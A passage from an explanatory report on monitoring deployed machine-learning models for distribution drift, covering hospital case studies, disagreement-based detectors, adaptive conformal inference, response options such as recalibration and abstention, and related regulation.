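| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 (alarm) |

No single week here is very unusual. At a true error rate of 5%, ten or more errors occur in about one week in 35. But the probability of eight or more errors in each of four consecutive weeks is only about 1 in 3,700, and the chart responds to that run. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but a later warning.

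Late labels also delay the warning. If investigators need three months to settle each case, the alarm for week 8 arrives in about week 21. The random sample is important too, because a bank that only counts complaints learns about honest payments its filter blocked only if the customers protest.

Hospitals can run a similar chart on a model's outputs when they have no labels. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried this with two commercial products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. For each abnormality, they first estimated the probability p of a positive output from the patient's age and sex. The chart adds up the evidence that the odds of a positive output have doubled. A positive output adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the total, which is 0.60 when p = 0.1, and a negative one subtracts ln(1 + p), which is 0.10. The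 researchers simulated 5,000 stable histories and set the threshold so that about 5% of them would cause a false alarm.

Outputs stayed stable for most abnormalities. However, this was a simulation on old X-rays, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. They planned to cover two British hospital groups but could report these results for only one, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted the second group's. Even a clear alarm would have been ambiguous, because positive outputs also become more frequent when more patients are ill.

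### Disagreement between models

An alarm is most useful if it sounds for harmful changes and not for harmless ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents *D3M* (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a method meant to do this without labels. It starts from the fact that models that fit the same training data tend to agree on familiar inputs but can differ on unfamiliar ones, as with the copies of ResNet-50 in the previous section.

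Developers who use D3M give each parameter in the classifier's last layer a range of plausible values instead of a single value, so they can draw many slightly different sets of answers from the classifier. Before release, they take a batch of held-out inputs, draw these sets, and record the largest share of inputs on which any set differs from the deployed model's answers. They repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal. After release, they calculate the same figure for each new batch and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded figures.

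For example, suppose the largest disagreement in a batch of 50 patients is normally over six patients at most. If it rises to 11, the hospital gets an alarm. If the hospital starts to admit many patients from a new suburb but the sets of answers agree about them as usual, no alarm goes off, although a two-sample test might well have reported the change.

Nguyen and colleagues try to prove that such disagreement implies a real loss of accuracy. They assume that the correct answer to each input has not changed, which excludes concept drift, as the two-worlds argument requires. Their proof also requires the probability of disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is the model's original error rate. But by definition, the probability of any event, including disagreement between two classifiers, can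 rise by at most κ, so the condition can never hold once the inputs have changed. Models may therefore disagree about new patients while the deployed one is right about them, and the case for D3M depends on its experiments.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew accuracy had dropped. They limited false alarms to 10% and compared D3M with seven other methods. One of these, Detectron, also measures disagreement, but it requires keeping the training data and training more models after release. The table shows the share of harmful changes each method detected.

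| Change | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Comparing outputs, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 40% | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M did almost as well as Detectron on the photographs and slides, even though it needs no training data after release. It was erratic on the heart patients. It detected 25% of changes with 20 patients, fewer than with 10, and with 50 its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across runs. Another method, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, detected 98% of the changes in the heart patients but only 4% of those in the photographs, so a developer can't assume that the detector that did best on someone else's data will do best on their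 own.

The researchers also tested D3M on a large set of hospital records. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy later, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. D3M did raise an alarm when they trained a model on adults under 53 and applied it to older patients.

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if harmful changes are rare. Suppose a hospital checks one batch a day with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and something is wrong on five days a year. At a detection rate of 74%, it gets about four correct alarms and 36 false ones a year. Staff who investigate every alarm will soon want a stricter threshold, which will miss more of the harmful changes.

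### Evidence from hospitals

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D estimated risk from scans. The study measured calibration as well as AUROC. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens, so that, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the model's predictions are too extreme.

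| System | AUROC before release | First six months | Later | Slope before release | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUROC had hardly moved. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same even when every predicted risk is too high. Doctors who act on the predicted risk can still be misled. If the slope and intercept that Kopanitsa reports for system A's later period describe one fitted line, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to a true risk of about 65%.

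Some of this was probably not drift. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was already 0.08 lower in the first three months, about a third of its eventual fall. This early drop may come from a difference between test data and live data that exists from the first day. Old records are complete, but a live system has to make its prediction while laboratory results are pending and nurses' notes are unfinished.

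Missing and late inputs were also more strongly associated with the later decline than changes in the patients were. For system A, the standardized association with calibration slope was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for patient demographics. Kopanitsa recommends these signals as an early warning because they are available at the moment of prediction, while labels took one to three days to arrive for system A and two to eight weeks for system C. This seems sensible, and counting empty fields takes little work. But the evidence comes from only four systems in one organization, and quantities that all change slowly over two years will often appear related. Counting empty fields would also not detect a change in what a completed field means.

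Subasri and colleagues also tested whether responding to a detected shift helps. They trained their model on data from 2010–2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, comparing a fixed version with one they retrained whenever the test detected a shift. They report that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic.

A gain of 0.44 can hardly be right. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the fixed model would have scored at most 0.56. The paper reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. If the retrained model scored in that range, the fixed one scored between 0.31 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The decimal point might be misplaced, since a gain of 0.044 would be plausible. Retraining may well have helped, but the study doesn't establish by how much. The researchers also seem to have chosen the retraining settings using the same 18 months of data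 they tested on, which would inflate the result, and those data cover only one pandemic.

Most hospitals appear to do much less than this. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, but the study found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI. One expert had worked at an institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suggest that institutions have little incentive to look for such problems, partly because they are not always liable for harm they didn't know about. If so, better detectors will change little unless institutions also have a reason to use them.

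### Adaptive conformal inference

A system can respond to rising errors by widening the range of its predictions instead of raising an alarm. Conformal prediction methods give a range of answers instead of a single one. A hospital might forecast that between 8 and 15 patients will arrive in the next hour, with the width chosen so that 90% of past ranges would have contained the true number. Future ranges may miss far more than 10% of the time unless past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely.

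In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a correction, adaptive conformal inference, that needs no such assumption. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the rate that the method aims for at step t. Let errₜ be 1 if the range missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows the next range slightly. One miss and nine hits cancel out.

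To see why the long-run miss rate must stay near 10%, add up the updates over T steps and rearrange:

(average of errₜ) − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The right-hand side is small because αₜ can't wander far. If it falls below 0, the method gives an unlimited range, which can't miss, so αₜ goes back up. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty and certain to miss, so αₜ comes down. It therefore always lies between −γ and 1 + γ, and the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

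(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For α = α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this is 0.91/100, or 0.0091. Over about 14 months of hourly forecasts, the miss rate will be within 0.91 percentage points of 10%. It can exceed 10% by at most 0.11 points, because αₜ starts only 0.1 above zero. The derivation does not depend on the data's distribution, so the result holds under any drift, including concept drift and attacks.

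The guarantee covers only the average, however. If a disaster begins when αₜ is 0.1, the forecasts can miss 12 hours in a row before the range becomes unlimited. After a long quiet period, αₜ may have risen to 0.5, which allows 56 misses in a row. The misses can also fall on the same hours every week. Friday and Saturday nights make up roughly a tenth of the week, so a method that missed all of them and nothing else would be close to its target.

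The ranges can also meet the guarantee without being useful. A program that ignored all data could give an unlimited range nine times in ten and an empty range the tenth time, and miss exactly 10% of the time. With a poor model or severe drift, adaptive conformal inference may behave almost this way. A larger γ makes it react faster, but the ranges also vary more in width. At γ = 0.1, a single miss lowers αₜ from 0.1 to 0.01.

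The method also needs a label after every step to calculate errₜ. A count of arrivals is available within the hour, but labels for sepsis took up to 14 days in Kopanitsa's study. With a 14-day delay, an hourly forecast would run 336 times before the first correction. No version of the method can work entirely without labels, for the reason given in the two-worlds argument.

### Choosing a response

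A team that has found a change, or suspects one, has several possible responses, and they suit different changes.

| Response | Change that it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration (rescaling the predicted risks) | Risks are too high or too low, but the ranking of cases is still right | The ranking has also become wrong |
| Retraining | Gradual drift with labels that arrive soon | The change is sudden, or the new labels mislead |
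| Abstention | Inputs are unlike the training data | Familiar-looking inputs have new correct answers |
| Restricted use | Developers can name the dangerous conditions and the system can detect them | The new hazard lies inside the limits |
| Human fallback | Unusual cases arrive a few at a time | Many arrive at once, or people have stopped checking |

Retraining is slow because it requires labeled cases from after the change. Suppose a hospital needs 300 new sepsis cases to retrain a model. If it admits 30 patients a day and 10% of them develop sepsis, collecting those cases takes 100 days. COVID-19, by comparison, changed the pattern of sepsis alerts within three weeks.

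When drift is gradual, retraining on a fixed schedule may waste effort. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares yearly retraining with a selective rule, using records of 1.35 million loans. The rule does nothing when the inputs have changed little, recalibrates when they have changed moderately and calibration is poor, and retrains when they have changed a lot. If a retraining counts as five units of effort and a recalibration as one, yearly retraining took 45 units over nine years. The selective rule took roughly 12, about 73% less, with only a modest loss of AUROC.

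The saving is probably smaller in practice. Rahman and Tabassum set the rule's thresholds using drift and performance from all nine years, which a lender in the third year could not have known. A loan can also default years after it is issued, so many of the labels would not have been available in time. Rahman and Tabassum also prefer rules that keep performance stable from year to year, but a consistently bad model would meet that standard too.

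Retraining can make a model worse. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a study of ways to update clinical models found that the newly trained models performed worse than the original in each scenario. This can happen when doctors act on the predictions. If a model warns of 100 deaths and treatment prevents 40 of them, the records show 40 high-risk patients who survived. A new model trained on those records will underestimate how dangerous their symptoms are. The study recommended recording when predictions influence treatment. A related problem occurs when a model is retrained on its own answers, as the jailbreak detector was.

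Abstention works immediately because it needs no new labels. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a sepsis model called COMPOSER and evaluates it on data from 515,720 patients in two US health systems. Before estimating a risk, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data resemble neither closely enough, it labels the case indeterminate. It did so for about 20% of assessments of patients without sepsis and 8% of assessments of patients with sepsis. In the median patient group, only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant assessment labeled indeterminate and so received no prediction.

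In intensive care at a hospital that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. In a unit with 20 patients, that would be about one an hour instead of six. But the share of alarms that were correct hardly differed (24.3% against 23.0%). For that to be true when false alarms fell by 85%, correct alarms would have had to fall by about 84%, which is impossible if both models detected 80% of sepsis cases, as they were meant to. The paper probably counts alarms differently for the false-alarm rate and the share that were correct, so it is hard to tell how much work nurses would save. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's method for handling missing data, so abstention may not explain all of the improvement.

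COMPOSER's test on later patients ended in February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most US hospitals. The model performed well, but these patients were much like the earlier ones. During the pandemic, the share of indeterminate cases might have jumped, which would have been a useful warning. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using that share to trigger a review of the model. They also admit that it isn't obvious what staff should do differently for an indeterminate patient than for one with a low score. Until that is settled, abstaining has much the same effect as reporting a low risk.

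Restricting use is simplest when evidence already shows where a model fails. In the Toronto study, models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but those trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones. A health system could therefore allow transfer only from academic to community hospitals. Developers can also restrict use after an incident, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. Places where the system no longer runs lose whatever it was contributing.

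Human fallback works only if people have enough time, as Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco blackout showed, and if they keep checking. Luis and colleagues asked X-ray readers at both hospital groups to accept or reject the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one group and rose at the other. They think the rise suggests automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine, but it might also mean that the readers learned to interpret the AI's reports. The study could not distinguish these explanations because it did not compare the readers' decisions with the correct diagnoses. If the cause was automation bias, a hospital that used readers' agreement as a substitute for labels would record an improvement while its readers were becoming less likely to catch the AI's errors.

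It is often best to combine several responses, starting with the fastest. A hospital facing a new disease can switch off the model's alerts on the first day, as the University of Michigan did in April 2020, and have doctors label a small random sample of patients over the following weeks. It can then decide whether to recalibrate or retrain the model. This plan works only if staff can still do the job without the model.

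### What authorities ask for

Official guidance on detecting drift is still limited. The NIST report on monitoring, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists drift detection among the unsolved challenges. Rao and colleagues found a general lack of trusted standards for monitoring. One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. The report describes these problems but does not set requirements. It also notes that relatively few of the papers and comments dealt with operational monitoring, which concerns whether the service as a whole keeps running. The robotaxis had this kind of problem during the blackout.

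The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect, assess and mitigate changes over time. It accepted comments until 1 December 2025. The request does not require manufacturers to do anything.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risk and to write a plan for it. They must actively collect and analyze performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy, so providers would presumably need at least some labels and could not rely on monitoring inputs alone. The article does not prescribe a detection method or specify how quickly a provider must notice a change.

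Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. They would take effect by 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so postponing those rules would in practice delay the monitoring duty too.
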